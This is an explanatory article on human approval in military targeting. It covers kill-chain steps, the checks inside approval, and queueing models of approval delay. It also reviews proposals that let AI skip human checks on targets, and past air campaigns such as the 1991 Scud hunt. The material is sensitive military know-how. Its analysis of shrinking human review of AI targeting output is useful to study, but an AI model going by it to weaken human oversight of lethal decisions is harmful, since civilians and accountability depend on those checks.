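# Human approval and decision speed in military targeting

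## How a target is found, approved and struck

In military targeting, armed forces choose what to attack, rank the targets and match each one to a weapon or some other response. When a target can move, they have to finish before it leaves. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003) reports that in the 1991 Gulf War, US forces took longer to locate Iraq's mobile Scud launchers than the Iraqi crews took to fire and drive away. By 2000, General John Jumper, then head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, wanted crews to strike such targets within "single-digit minutes". Armed forces have sought that speed largely through sensor-to-effector links, which carry data from the sensor that found a target to the weapon that will strike it. Most of these arrangements still contain at least one approval step, where the sequence stops until an authorised person allows it to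 continue.

The targeting sequence, informally called the "kill chain", has six steps in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual on targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Targeting School was still teaching the same six in August 2026, according to its *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026). Allied versions differ slightly. Italy's reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) cites a version that adds a step, "exploit", for collecting intelligence from the strike. The manual that covers the procedure in detail, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution, so outsiders know the order of the steps much better than how each one is carried out.

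### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Planners distinguish two kinds of targeting by how much time they have. Deliberate targeting covers targets staff know about early enough to include in a plan, such as the air tasking order, which assigns each day's aircraft to missions. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear, or that staff identify, too late to include, usually within the current 24-hour period.

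Fixed and mobile targets can each be planned or urgent, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and a bridge they meant to destroy at a set hour becomes urgent if the enemy column reaches it early. The steps are the same in substance for planned and urgent targets, but with a planned target, staff have made most of the decisions before take-off and only confirm during the mission that those decisions still hold.

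A time-sensitive target is one that forces must strike soon because it is dangerous or will soon move or vanish. The joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, sets the criteria. These targets mostly call for dynamic targeting, but staff can prepare much of the work in advance.

### One dynamic strike

Suppose a truck-mounted missile launcher leaves a shed while the day's air plan is under way. The example is invented, but its steps and roles come from the two US publications. Most of the people who deal with the launcher work in the combat operations division, which manages the current day's missions. The division is part of an air operations centre, the headquarters from which the air commander runs the campaign.

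*Find* begins when a drone's camera or a radar aircraft detects a vehicle in an area that intelligence staff had marked as a likely launch site. The vehicle is now an "emerging target", though the staff may not yet know whether it is urgent or hostile. They can discard it, place it on the no-strike list, pass it to the deliberate targeting planners, keep watching, or nominate it for the next step.

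To *fix* the launcher, they use more sensors to identify and locate it precisely enough for a weapon. According to Danskine's *Time-Sensitive Targeting Model* (2001), how accurately they must locate it depends on the weapon (a jammer needs little accuracy, a satellite-guided bomb a great deal), and how accurately they must identify it depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire. The staff also estimate how long the launcher will stay within reach, which sets the deadline for everyone else.

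*Track* then continues through all the later steps. Someone has to keep a sensor on the truck until the staff know the effect of the strike. If the truck disappears behind a hill, they will probably have to repeat the fix, and perhaps the find as well.

Most of the deciding happens in the fourth step, called *target*. Operations staff first validate the launcher by checking that attacking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and that no restriction protects it. Targeteers, the specialists who match weapons to targets, work out which weapon would have the desired effect. Others look for an aircraft with that weapon and enough fuel. Liaison officers from the ground forces, special forces and allies report where their own people are. The division draws up options and recommends one, which an officer with approval authority accepts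 or rejects. The U.S. Air Force warns that this can be the longest step because it has so many requirements.

In the *engage* step, the centre sends the order, which the crew must receive and understand. They may also need a final "cleared to target" from a controller on the ground or in a command aircraft. Identification continues throughout, since a change at the site may alter the decision. In the *assess* step, sensor operators and analysts confirm whether the weapon hit and make a first estimate of the damage. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorise a second attack. A fuller assessment follows.

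A single armed drone can carry out nearly all of this. Its crew find and fix the launcher almost at once, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that coordination and approval may then take much less time.

### The checks inside "human approval"

The phrase "human approval" covers at least five checks, which different people make and which answer different questions.

Positive identification establishes that an object is what the staff think it is, and a target is not valid without it. Sensor operators and analysts make the identification from visual recognition, electronic emissions, friend-or-foe transponders and similar evidence. They do this during the fix step, well before anyone asks a commander for permission to strike.

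An analyst trained by the US military estimates the civilian harm; the Joint Targeting School (2026) runs a five-day qualification course. The method in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) has five levels, from an initial analysis through the effects of particular weapons to an estimate of casualties. The current edition dates from July 2024, so the exact thresholds from 2015 may no longer apply, but the 2015 edition still usefully explains the estimate's purpose. The estimate informs the commander's decision but does not determine it, and staff should not use it as the only reason to delay an attack on a lawful target. If the expected harm exceeds the limits for the theatre, the Joint Chiefs of Staff direct that the request go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Both the analysis and any referral can therefore delay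 a strike, and the referral could easily take longer.

A military lawyer, called the staff judge advocate in US forces, advises the commander on the law of war and on how to interpret the rules of engagement, but the commander makes the decision. Lawyers also help to draft those rules, long before the launcher appears.

Deconfliction means making sure that no aircraft, patrol or allied unit is in the way of the weapon. Liaison officers matter most here because they know things about their own forces that the air staff may not.

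The last step is the commander's authorisation, though someone more junior often gives it. The amount of human approval may therefore differ greatly between strikes. A joint force commander can delegate the authority to engage time-sensitive targets to the air commander, who can pass it to the director of the operations centre or the chief of its combat operations division. For some events, the centre can pass it to the aircrew, with criteria they must meet before releasing a weapon. For certain sensitive targets, the authority stays above the joint force commander.

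### What can overlap and what must wait

Some of these checks depend on one another. The crew cannot fire before authorisation, and the authorising officer needs the results of the other checks. An analyst cannot finish the estimate of civilian harm without a location and a proposed weapon, because a building may be safe from a small bomb but not from a large one. A lawyer can follow the case from the start but can hardly advise whether the harm would be proportionate until the estimate is ready.

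Much of the remaining work can be done at the same time. Locating and identifying a target can happen in parallel if different sensors do them, as Danskine pointed out. Staff can look for aircraft, check the weather and begin to clear the airspace while analysts are still identifying the target. The U.S. Air Force advises commanders to consider doing dynamic targeting tasks simultaneously.

Whether the steps run in sequence or overlap also determines how much time a faster tool saves. In a hypothetical case, once the sensors have the launcher's position, identification takes six minutes, the harm estimate five, clearance four and legal advice two. In sequence, these steps take 17 minutes. If the estimate and clearance run during identification, the total is eight minutes, six for identification and then two for legal advice. Software that cuts the estimate from five minutes to one saves four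 minutes when the steps run in sequence, but none when they overlap this way, because the estimate already finishes before identification does.

If the steps overlap and the vehicle turns out to be a fuel truck, the staff have wasted their work on the other steps. Estimates of civilian harm also become outdated as people move. The U.S. Air Force warns that shortening the decision can reduce coordination between units, increase the chance of hitting friendly forces or civilians, and lead to the use of whatever weapon is near instead of the best one.

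### In the loop, on the loop and pre-authorisation

A person is *in the loop* when no weapon fires until that person approves. In the launcher strike, for example, the crew don't fire until the centre sends the order.

A person is *on the loop* when the system proceeds unless that person stops it in time. For example, a ship's defensive gun in automatic mode fires at an incoming missile unless the operator intervenes.

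*Pre-authorisation* is approval that a commander gives in advance for a class of targets, an area or a period. For instance, a commander might allow crews to attack any vehicle moving near a known anti-aircraft missile site until midnight. Danskine listed "kill boxes" and "free fire zones", marked areas where crews may attack with fewer further checks, among the methods a commander can use when a mistake would have only minor political or military consequences. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the key to success against time-sensitive targets is to do as much coordination and decision-making as possible beforehand.

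Pre-authorisation moves the commander's decision to before timing of the strike begins, so approval may appear to have taken no time in the strike record. A crew must still judge, within minutes, whether the vehicle on the screen belongs to the approved class. The categories can also combine. A pilot who attacks under a pre-authorisation still chooses to release the bomb. One observer might describe that strike as having a human in the loop, while another might object that no commander considered that particular truck.

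### Three measures of speed

*Engagement time* runs from first detection to either weapon release or impact, and anyone citing a figure needs to specify which. It includes delays that neither data links nor approvers control, such as the aircraft's flight time to the target. Major General Daniel Leaf, then in charge of the US Air Force's operational requirements, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that if an aircraft is 20 minutes away, no data link will shorten the kill chain to nine minutes.

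*Decision latency* is the part of engagement time between the moment staff present a target to the approver and the moment the approver answers, including any time the request spends waiting. It depends on how much work staff finish before they present the target. For example, time spent on the harm estimate adds to engagement time, but it also counts as decision latency if the approver asks for the estimate after the target is presented.

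*Throughput* is the number of targets a force processes in an hour or a day. A team that spends 30 minutes on each target, one at a time, handles two an hour. Four such teams handle eight, but each target still takes 30 minutes. If decision-support software, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, lets a staff process more targets, that alone does not show that any single strike came faster.

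Decision latency can rise while engagement time stays the same, as an invented timeline shows. A drone detects the launcher at 10:00, and staff send the approver a request to strike it at 10:20. The approver answers at 10:35 and the crew release a weapon at 10:40. Engagement time to release is 40 minutes and decision latency is 15. A new link then delivers the target data 15 minutes earlier, so the request reaches the approver at 10:05. But the approver is busy with another case until 10:20 and again answers at 10:35, and the crew again release at 10:40. Decision latency has doubled to 30 minutes, but engagement time to release is still 40, so the launcher has had just as long to get away.

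Judging whether real engagements look like this requires knowing how much time was saved by linking sensors to weapons, how much of that saving remained after the wait for approval, and how well both were measured. Measurement was already in doubt in 2004, when the US Congress's auditors at GAO published a review of the campaigns in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The review, *Military Operations*, credited better networks with reducing the time for analysis and decisions, but the auditors could not establish how much faster operations had become because the Department of Defense had no detailed measures of it.

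## What models predict when a person must approve

The simplest model of a strike adds up the time that each step takes. In an invented case, a missile launcher drives into a drone's view. Staff need 10 minutes to detect it in the pictures and 20 to get the data to the headquarters that decides on strikes. The approver answers after 6 minutes. Assigning a weapon and flying it to the launcher takes another 15. From the launcher's appearance to impact, the total is 51 minutes. (Engagement time starts at detection, so it is 41.)

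A new sensor-to-effector link cuts detection to 2 minutes and data transfer to 1, which reduces the total from 51 minutes to 24. The approver still takes 6 minutes, so the approval step does not reduce the 27 minutes saved. Anyone who claims that human approval cancels the benefit of faster links therefore has to show where the extra delay comes from.

With the link, approval's share of the total time rises from 12% to 25%, though the approver works exactly as fast as before. Removing approval would save six minutes in either case, shortening the sequence from 51 minutes to 45 without the link and from 24 to 18 with it. The larger proportional saving makes removing approval more tempting.

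Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that the part of a program that has to run in sequence limits how much extra processors can speed up the whole. Amdahl's law, the formula that grew out of his argument, works for any sequence of tasks:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that an improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Detection and transfer took 30 of the 51 minutes, so p is 0.59, and the link made them ten times faster, so s is 10. The formula gives a speed-up of 2.1, which matches 51 divided by 24. Even if the link cut detection and transfer to zero, 21 minutes would remain and the speed-up would be only 2.4. The weapon accounts for most of those 21 minutes, so in this example a faster aircraft could save more time than a faster approver.

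The formula assumes that the steps run one after another and that speeding up one does not affect the others. Both assumptions can fail when a person must approve.

### Waiting for the approver

The approver in the example may spend only part of the 6 minutes reviewing the launcher. Suppose each target needs 3 minutes of review on average, and requests arrive at 10 an hour. Requests that arrive while the approver is busy have to wait. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, the decision latency, or average time from request to answer, is 1/(μ − λ). Here μ is the rate at which the approver could work without a pause, 20 targets an hour, and λ is the rate at which requests arrive, 10 an hour. The result is a tenth of an hour, or 6 minutes, half of it waiting.

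A link that finds launchers sooner will probably also find more of them. If nominations rise to 18 an hour, the approver can still keep up and is busy 90% of the time, but the average approval time becomes 1/(20 − 18) hours, or 30 minutes. The approver still spends only three minutes on each nomination, and the other 27 are waiting. The total becomes 2 + 1 + 30 + 15, or 48 minutes, only three minutes less than before the link. At 20 or more nominations an hour, there is no stable average, and the queue grows for as long as the pace lasts.

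The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that a single approver takes requests in order, never rests, and never drops one because the target has left. The pace also has to last, because a queue this close to capacity takes many hours to build up to its average. A one-hour surge would cause waits shorter than 30 minutes. Nominations that come in clusters, as they might at the start of an offensive, cause longer waits than the formula gives for the same hourly rate.

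Published counts suggest that past campaigns rarely approached 18 requests an hour. Newman, Sokoly and colleagues (2005), in *Time Sensitive/Dynamic Targeting Analysis Techniques and Results*, cite US figures for the 2003 invasion of Iraq: 156 missions against time-sensitive targets and 686 against other dynamic targets, out of some 30,000 targets nominated. Over roughly a month, that is about one such mission an hour. At one request an hour, an approver who needs 3 minutes per request answers after 3.2 minutes on average, so there is almost no queue. A war between large armies could produce far more requests. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, expect thousands of targets a day, but one approver taking 3 minutes per target can clear at most 480 a day, even without stopping. Whether approval causes a long delay therefore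 depends at least as much on the kind of war as on the approver.

Adding a second approver greatly shortens the wait. *SARC* (2026), a framework for supervising AI agents, includes the standard formula for several reviewers who share one queue. The average wait is the probability that all of them are busy, divided by (cμ − λ), where c is the number of reviewers. With two approvers and 18 requests an hour, both are busy when about 28% of requests arrive, and the average wait across all requests is 46 seconds. Adding 3 minutes of review brings decision latency to about 3.8 minutes and the total to about 22 minutes. If each approver took a fixed half of the requests instead, average decision latency would be about 5.5 minutes, because one could sit idle while the other had a backlog.

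Armed forces can't always add a second approver. Both approvers need the authority to decide and enough knowledge of the operation to do so. For some sensitive targets, only one senior person has that authority, no matter how many requests arrive.

An overloaded queue also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers in time. *SARC* treats such a request as refused, because letting the action proceed would remove oversight when reviewers are busiest. In-the-loop control also blocks any action that nobody has approved, so an overloaded force misses some targets. Under on-the-loop control, an action proceeds unless someone stops it, so overload means that some actions go unchecked.

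### Little's law

John Little, an operations researcher, proved in 1961 that the average number of items in a system equals their average arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays (L = λW). Little's law holds however arrivals or review times vary, as long as the averages are stable over a long period.

In the example, when 10 requests arrive an hour and each takes 6 minutes, an average of one is waiting or with the approver. When 18 arrive an hour and each takes 30 minutes, the average is nine. The law also lets an outsider estimate decision latency without timing any strikes. If a headquarters answers 18 requests an hour and has nine pending on average, its average latency is half an hour.

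Throughput can rise while each strike takes longer. When nominations rose in the example, the force went from 10 targets an hour to 18, an 80% improvement in throughput, but the time from a launcher's appearance to impact doubled from 24 minutes to 48.

### When the approver speeds up

So far the approver has needed 3 minutes on average, whatever the length of the queue. A more general formula separates the effects of load and variation. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use it to study offices where people review work that AI has drafted, such as legal files or computer code. In their model, the average wait before review begins is the product of three terms:

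wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

The first term depends on ρ, the share of time the reviewer is busy. In the second, c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average, so it is 0 when every review takes equally long and 1 for the exponential distribution. In the example with 18 requests an hour, identical 3-minute reviews would cut the average decision latency from 30 minutes to 16.5. If most targets were easy but a few needed a new estimate of civilian harm or a call to a higher headquarters, c² might be 3, and the average would rise to 57 minutes because other requests would have to wait behind the hard cases.

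Buyers of software that speeds up the typical approval could find that average waits get longer. Bartolucci and Vivo work through a case in which AI assistance cuts the average human effort per task from 60 minutes to 51 but lets through some errors that later need long repairs. The average wait then rises unless the office was already busy more than about 76% of the time. The two researchers chose these numbers to illustrate the effect and did not measure them in any office, military or civilian. But the same problem probably affects any approver who sometimes has to undo a bad recommendation.

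A busy approver may also spend less time checking each target. The temptation is strong because, in the queue with 18 requests an hour, cutting the average review from 3 minutes to 2 reduces decision latency from 30 minutes to 5.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that even a perfectly rational reviewer would let some items pass unexamined. Their reviewer looks briefly at each item, judges how likely it is to contain an error, and examines it only if that probability exceeds θ/(κK). Here θ is the harm that a minute's delay does to everyone else in the queue, κ is the rate at which review finds errors, and K is the harm that a missed error does. As the queue grows, θ rises and more items pass unexamined. In one of their calculations, the threshold rises from about 11% to 33% as riskier work arrives more often, so the reviewer becomes less careful as errors become more common.

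Military approvers should be less likely to skip checks when the queue grows. A mistaken strike can kill civilians, so K ought to be very large, which lowers the threshold. Orders may also require certain checks on every target, however long the queue is. But if approvers do skip checks, it will not be visible in timing records, because the 30-minute average never appears and the process looks efficient.

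The harm from shortening a review depends on how accuracy changes with time. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) assumes that an operator's chance of a correct decision stays low until a critical moment and then jumps. If that is roughly right, cutting a 3-minute review to 2 might barely affect accuracy or eliminate most of it, depending on whether the jump falls between those times. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) makes review time depend on thoroughness and on the operator's mental state, and Berman (2006), an Israeli air force major, included the operator's cognition in a model of aircraft hunting time-sensitive targets. These assumptions are more realistic than a constant rate, but the models need data that can only come from measuring real operators, for example in laboratory experiments.

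### Sending the weapon before the answer

In the example, the aircraft waits for approval before setting off. It could instead leave as soon as staff send the request, and the crew could receive the answer on the way. At 10 requests an hour, approval takes an average of 6 minutes, which is less than the 15 minutes of assignment and flight, so the total would fall from 24 minutes to 18. Approval would add time only if the answer came after the aircraft arrived.

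Calculating with average answer times slightly understates the total time when approval overlaps with other work. Under the simple queue's assumptions, about 8% of answers take longer than 15 minutes, which raises the average total to about 18.5 minutes. At 18 requests an hour with one approver, about 61% of answers take longer than 15 minutes, and the average total is about 36 minutes, compared with 48 without overlap. Overlap removes a much larger share of the delay from short approvals than from long ones.

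The method has drawbacks. If the approver rejects a target while an aircraft is flying towards it, the aircraft has wasted fuel and been unavailable for other tasks. The weapon must also be able to turn back or hold its fire. An artillery crew can aim before approval but must wait for it before firing, because they can't recall a shell.

The value of the minutes saved depends on how long the launcher stays. If launchers stay for 30 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave in any minute, however long they have been there, the chance that one is still present after t minutes is e^(−t/30). That chance is 18% at 51 minutes, 45% at 24 and 20% at 48.

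| Invented case | Detection | Transfer | Approval | Weapon | Total (min) | Launcher still there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link, 10 requests an hour | 10 | 20 | 6 | 15 | 51 | 18% |
| Link, 10 an hour | 2 | 1 | 6 | 15 | 24 | 45% |
| Link, 18 an hour, one approver | 2 | 1 | 30 | 15 | 48 | 20% |
| Link, 18 an hour, two approvers | 2 | 1 | 3.8 | 15 | 21.8 | 48% |
| Link, 10 an hour, approval during flight | 2 | 1 | 6, within the 15 | 15 | 18 | 55% |

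These percentages assume that every strike takes exactly the average time. Real waits would vary, and some requests would reach the approver at a quiet moment. Including that variation raises the chance in the crowded one-approver case from 20% to about 27%, still far below 45%. The calculation also assumes that launcher crews don't change their behavior, but crews who learn that strikes now take 24 minutes have good reason to leave after 15. The time limit is even stricter against an incoming missile, because the missile's flight time sets it.

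### The simulation for the 2004 experiment

The US Air Force paid for a much more detailed model of the same kind. From 2002, the contractor SRA International simulated how an air operations centre handles time-sensitive and dynamic targets. Newman and colleagues, who worked on the project, describe using Extend, a commercial program designed for factories. A possible target moves through the simulated centre from desk to desk, like a part on a production line, and waits whenever the person who must handle it next is busy.

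The team based the model on Air Force procedures, interviews with veterans of the campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq, and visits to centres in South Korea, South Carolina and Nevada. For every desk, the program recorded how long tasks waited, how long the work took and what share of the time the person was busy. The team had recently obtained computer logs from the 2003 Iraq campaign but had not yet added them to the model. The simulated times may therefore depend heavily on what people remembered and what the manuals prescribed.

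The team tested a new system by building two versions of the model that differed only in that system and comparing the results. They did this for four projects in the Joint Expeditionary Force Experiment 2004 (JEFX 04), an Air Force trial of new equipment.

- Network Centric Collaborative Targeting, which lets sensors cue one another automatically, improved the simulated targeting timeline by 18% to 83%, depending on the scenario.
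- GRIDLOCK, which matches new images to a reference database so that staff can read off precise coordinates, gave an improvement of 19% to 69%.
- A tool for detecting and locating the jamming of satellite communications gave 52% by itself, and 65% to 78% in combination with the two systems above.
- Project Suter III, which combined intelligence and operations against terrorist networks, gave 7% to 26%, or 39% to 51% in combination with the same two.

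These are predictions for the experiment, not times measured during it. The ranges are also wide. An 18% improvement might go unnoticed in a busy headquarters, while an 83% improvement would cut an hour to about 10 minutes.

This model treats the approver as another desk. The simulated timeline covers processing a nomination, developing a solution, approving it and releasing the orders, but Newman and colleagues do not report how much of the total was approval or how the approver's queue changed when each new system arrived. They warn that a system can do its own task very well and yet only move the bottleneck to another desk. Without figures for the approval desk, a reader can't tell whether that happened here. Some of the gain from Suter III came from removing checks rather than speeding them up, since its non-explosive methods often let staff skip detailed identification and estimates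 of collateral damage.

Validation is the weakest part of the work. The team briefed its customers on the model, asked for comments and took the model's use in later projects as further confirmation. Experts can spot a missing desk or an absurd delay this way, but they can't confirm that a predicted 52% is right without comparing simulated times with measured ones, and the paper reports no such comparison. The results are more useful for ranking the four projects, which was the main purpose, than for forecasting how many minutes each would save.

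Newman and colleagues include a chart of simulated targeting times from this model, with a minimum of 8 minutes, an average of 20 and a maximum of 29. The chart illustrates the kind of timeline the software produces and is not tied to a scenario. The 20-minute average excludes the search for the target and the flight to it. Lo and Au, in *Improving the Kill Chain for Prosecution of Time Sensitive Targets* (2010), cite the paper for 20 minutes as a general average for dynamic targeting, and contrast it with another account's figure of about an hour.

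Lo and Au, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, also built their own simulation of an operations centre. They sent 25 targets through it at intervals ranging from 90 minutes down to 5, and repeated each run ten times. A backlog formed only when targets arrived more often than one every 30 minutes. The overloaded person was the dynamic targeting officer, who coordinates each case between the specialists, rather than the chief of combat operations, who approves it or passes it to a higher commander. Their remedy was to have several people do the coordinating.

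The published version uses fictitious timings, so its 30-minute limit is not evidence about any real headquarters. Where the bottleneck occurs also depends on those timings. The simulation does illustrate how easy it is, when reading real records, to mistake a long delay before a strike for slow approval, even though the request has not yet reached the approver.

### Fewer checks for some targets

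If human checks form queues, a force can add people or remove checks. Lowrance and colleagues at the US Army War College propose removing checks selectively, in a paper hosted by West Point. They worry that AI could search satellite images in seconds and produce thousands of possible targets, which would then wait for analysts to inspect them.

The process has four stages after the AI begins its search: detecting a target, choosing a weapon, assessing the risk to civilians and friendly forces, and authorising the strike. A controller decides how many human checks each target gets. With maximum involvement, a person must verify the AI's output at every stage. With moderate involvement, a person checks the detection or the risk assessment only if it misses a strict threshold. With minimum involvement, the AI carries out the first three stages by itself. A human officer authorises the strike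 in all three versions.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, a method that lets a number belong partly to more than one category. Its two inputs, each from 0 to 100, are the AI's confidence that it has found a target and the risk the commander will accept, which the commander sets on a dial. In the paper's example, a risk setting of 33 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 as half "moderate" and half "high". Four of the controller's nine rules then apply, each with a weight of a quarter (0.5 × 0.5), including one that prescribes moderate involvement when both inputs are moderate. The controller averages the four results on a scale from 0 to 1 and chooses minimum involvement below 0.25, maximum above 0.75 and moderate in between. Because the categories are gradual, a one-point change in confidence doesn't abruptly switch a whole set of checks on or off.

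The proposal would shorten the queues in the early stages, but every target would still go to an authorising officer. Requests would reach that officer faster, and the calculation for 18 requests an hour would apply. Lowrance and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest giving several officers the authority and having busy headquarters pass targets to quieter ones. This is the shared queue described earlier, and the design probably depends on it more than on the fuzzy logic.

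Under minimum involvement, the officer is the first person to look at the target, but must still work quickly enough to avoid becoming the bottleneck. In the paper, this last check is a safeguard that makes it reasonable to relax the earlier ones. That holds only if the officer has the time and information to catch what analysts would have caught.

Much also depends on the confidence score. An image classifier can give a wrong answer a high score, especially when the images differ from those it trained on. Lowrance and colleagues give the example of a system that learned from exposed targets in summer and then has to find half-hidden ones in winter. A high score in those conditions would reduce human checking when the army needs it most. They suggest spot checks of the sensor data to find targets the AI has missed. They have not tested the controller and give no times, so its effect on speed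 is a reasonable guess.

### How much the approver changes

A delay for approval is easier to justify if the approver sometimes changes the outcome. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) provides a way to estimate how much the approver changes it. In the paper's main example, a weapon system classifies each object as a target or as "noise", meaning an object that resembles a target but should not be attacked. A person sees the classification, combines it with other information and decides whether to engage.

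Their measure uses entropy, which expresses how unpredictable an outcome is. The human share of responsibility is H(Z|Y)/H(Z), where Z is the final decision to engage or not and Y is the machine's classification. The denominator is how uncertain the decision is to an observer who knows nothing about the case, and the numerator is how uncertain it remains once the observer knows the classification. The human share is zero if the person always follows the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and 100% if the classification doesn't help predict the decision.

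In another invented case, the machine labels 20 of 100 objects as targets, and the person engages 18 of those and none of the rest. The human share is about 14%, even though the person stopped one attack in ten.

Douer and Meyer then calculate what a rational person would do with machines of different quality. When the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from noise, the human share falls below 20%, and when it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. When the two are equally good, the share is 40% to 60% if both are accurate and 60% to 80% if both are poor. The share also rises when the person and the machine weigh mistakes very differently, because the person no longer trusts the machine to make the right trade-off. With a machine three times as good as the person, this can raise the share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

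The approver in this model is fully rational, knows exactly how reliable the machine is, and observes some feature of the object that the machine does not use, such as its appearance when the machine relies on radio emissions. A real approver may have only the machine's summary. For the idealized approver, a low human share is the correct response to a better machine rather than a sign of laziness or automation bias (the tendency to accept a recommendation without checking it enough). Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop does not by itself give the human much influence. In their model, in-the-loop and on-the-loop control can produce the same human share, because the person has the same information and final say in both.

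The 14% figure does not measure the approver's value, because entropy reflects how often and how unpredictably the person departs from the machine, but not what was at stake. If one of the two attacks that the person stopped in the invented case would have hit a school bus, the human share would still be 14%. The share also depends on which objects the calculation includes. Among the 20 that the machine labelled as targets, the classification never varies, so every difference in the outcome comes from the person and the human share is 100%. A headquarters that sends its approvers only machine-selected targets could report either 14% or 100%.

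The ResQu model leaves out time, which is its largest gap for decision speed. An approver contributes most by consulting something the machine has not seen, such as a second sensor or a nearby patrol, and that takes minutes. Reducing review from 3 minutes to 30 seconds would greatly shorten the queue, but it might leave the approver with only the machine's recommendation. The model can't show how quickly the human share would fall as review gets shorter. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the model with people's behaviour in the laboratory but left the effect of decision time for later work.

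## Air campaigns from 1991 to 2017

In the models, approval takes minutes unless requests pile up. In the US-led air wars between 1991 and 2003, reported waits ranged from almost nothing to two weeks. The length seems to have depended more on who had to approve the targets than on how many were waiting. Most published times come from single strikes that an officer or journalist chose to recount, and the times are measured between different points.

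### The Scud hunt of 1991

In the Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. US satellites detected all 88 launches, according to Chapman's *Organizational Concepts for the Sensor-to-Shooter World* (1997), and relayed six minutes' warning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. *The Iraqi File* (2003), from the same magazine, reports that it normally took several hours to process the intelligence, pass it to combat units and get aircraft into the air to strike back, not counting the time from take-off to attack.

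A launcher could be five miles from its launch site in ten minutes, according to Pentagon figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. A pilot who arrived then might have to search a circle with a five-mile radius, which covers 78 square miles. The area grows with the square of the delay, so at the same speed it would be about 20 square miles after five minutes and more than 2,800 after an hour.

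Commanders tried to remove the delay by keeping strike aircraft over the likely launch areas. On 9 February 1991, according to a log that Chapman quotes, two F-15E crews saw a launch and two more aircraft arrived within five minutes, but nobody found the launcher. In a passage reproduced by PBS, Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen's 1993 summary of the Gulf War Air Power Survey counts 42 launches that crews of orbiting strike aircraft saw. The crews could then see the target well enough to drop weapons in only eight cases. Keaney and Cohen blame the aircraft's sensors, which had little chance of picking out a launcher even when the crew knew roughly where to look.

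The aircrews probably destroyed fewer Scud launchers than they believed. They reported striking about 100, but most and possibly all of these were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like Scuds to a sensor, according to the US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*. UN inspectors found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any mobile launchers. The hunt may still have made the Iraqi launch crews more cautious, since launches fell from five a day in the first ten days to slightly more than one a day afterwards.

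Approval had little to do with the failure. According to *Reach-Forward* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002), a pilot who checked in with a command aircraft near the battle received a target under that day's rules of engagement. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the theatre commander, did not monitor strikes as they happened. After an attack on the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad reportedly killed more than 200 civilians, he began reviewing every Baghdad target each day before the missions flew. Faster approval would not have helped the crews in the other 34 sightings, because they had no target to submit.

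### Information sent to the cockpit

Chapman, a US Air Force major who had flown 23 combat missions in the Gulf War, examined whether sending real-time information directly to aircrews would shorten the time commanders need to decide. In his mid-1990s scenario, a U-2 spy plane takes a radar image of an area with Scud launchers, and the finished product reaches the air commander three hours later. Aircraft destroy the fixed launchers, but the mobile ones have already left. Actual processing times were secret, and Chapman offers three hours as a realistic figure.

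He then describes how the same attack might go with better links. A satellite detects a launch, other aircraft narrow down the position, and a radar plane tracks the launcher as it drives away. Meanwhile, staff redirect F-15s already on their way to another target and send the crews a new route, photographs and constantly updated coordinates. The attack follows within minutes.

Despite this, Chapman concluded that the effect on the targeting process would be evolutionary, because much of the work still depended on people. Specialists had to choose the munitions and the aim point, and turn raw images into something a crew could use in flight. The officer running the day's missions had to decide whether the new target was worth diverting an aircraft and, if so, find one that had not begun its attack run and had suitable weapons, enough fuel and passable weather. Someone might also have to cover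 that aircraft's original target. Faster links deliver the information for these decisions sooner, but people still need time to make them.

Chapman thought the larger benefit was flexibility. Planners had to nominate fixed targets 40 hours before the start of the day of the attack, so diverting an aircraft in flight could save most of two days. Crews had done this in 1991, but often with little more than a set of coordinates. He expected better information to make such diversions succeed more often.

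He also predicted that, in the near term, real-time information would more likely strengthen the air commander's central control than let aircrews choose their own targets. His evidence came from doctrine, interviews, an exercise and a 1995 demonstration of sending data to aircraft in flight. He had no measurements of engagement times with and without the new links, so his study is best read as an informed forecast, though the next three wars confirmed much of it.

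### Two weeks for a fixed target

The longest approval time in this record comes from the Kosovo war. In NATO's 78-day air campaign against Serbia in 1999, approving a fixed target took 14 days on average, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* (2002). The magazine repeated the figure a year later, but neither article gives a source, explains when the approval period began or says whether the average includes rejected targets.

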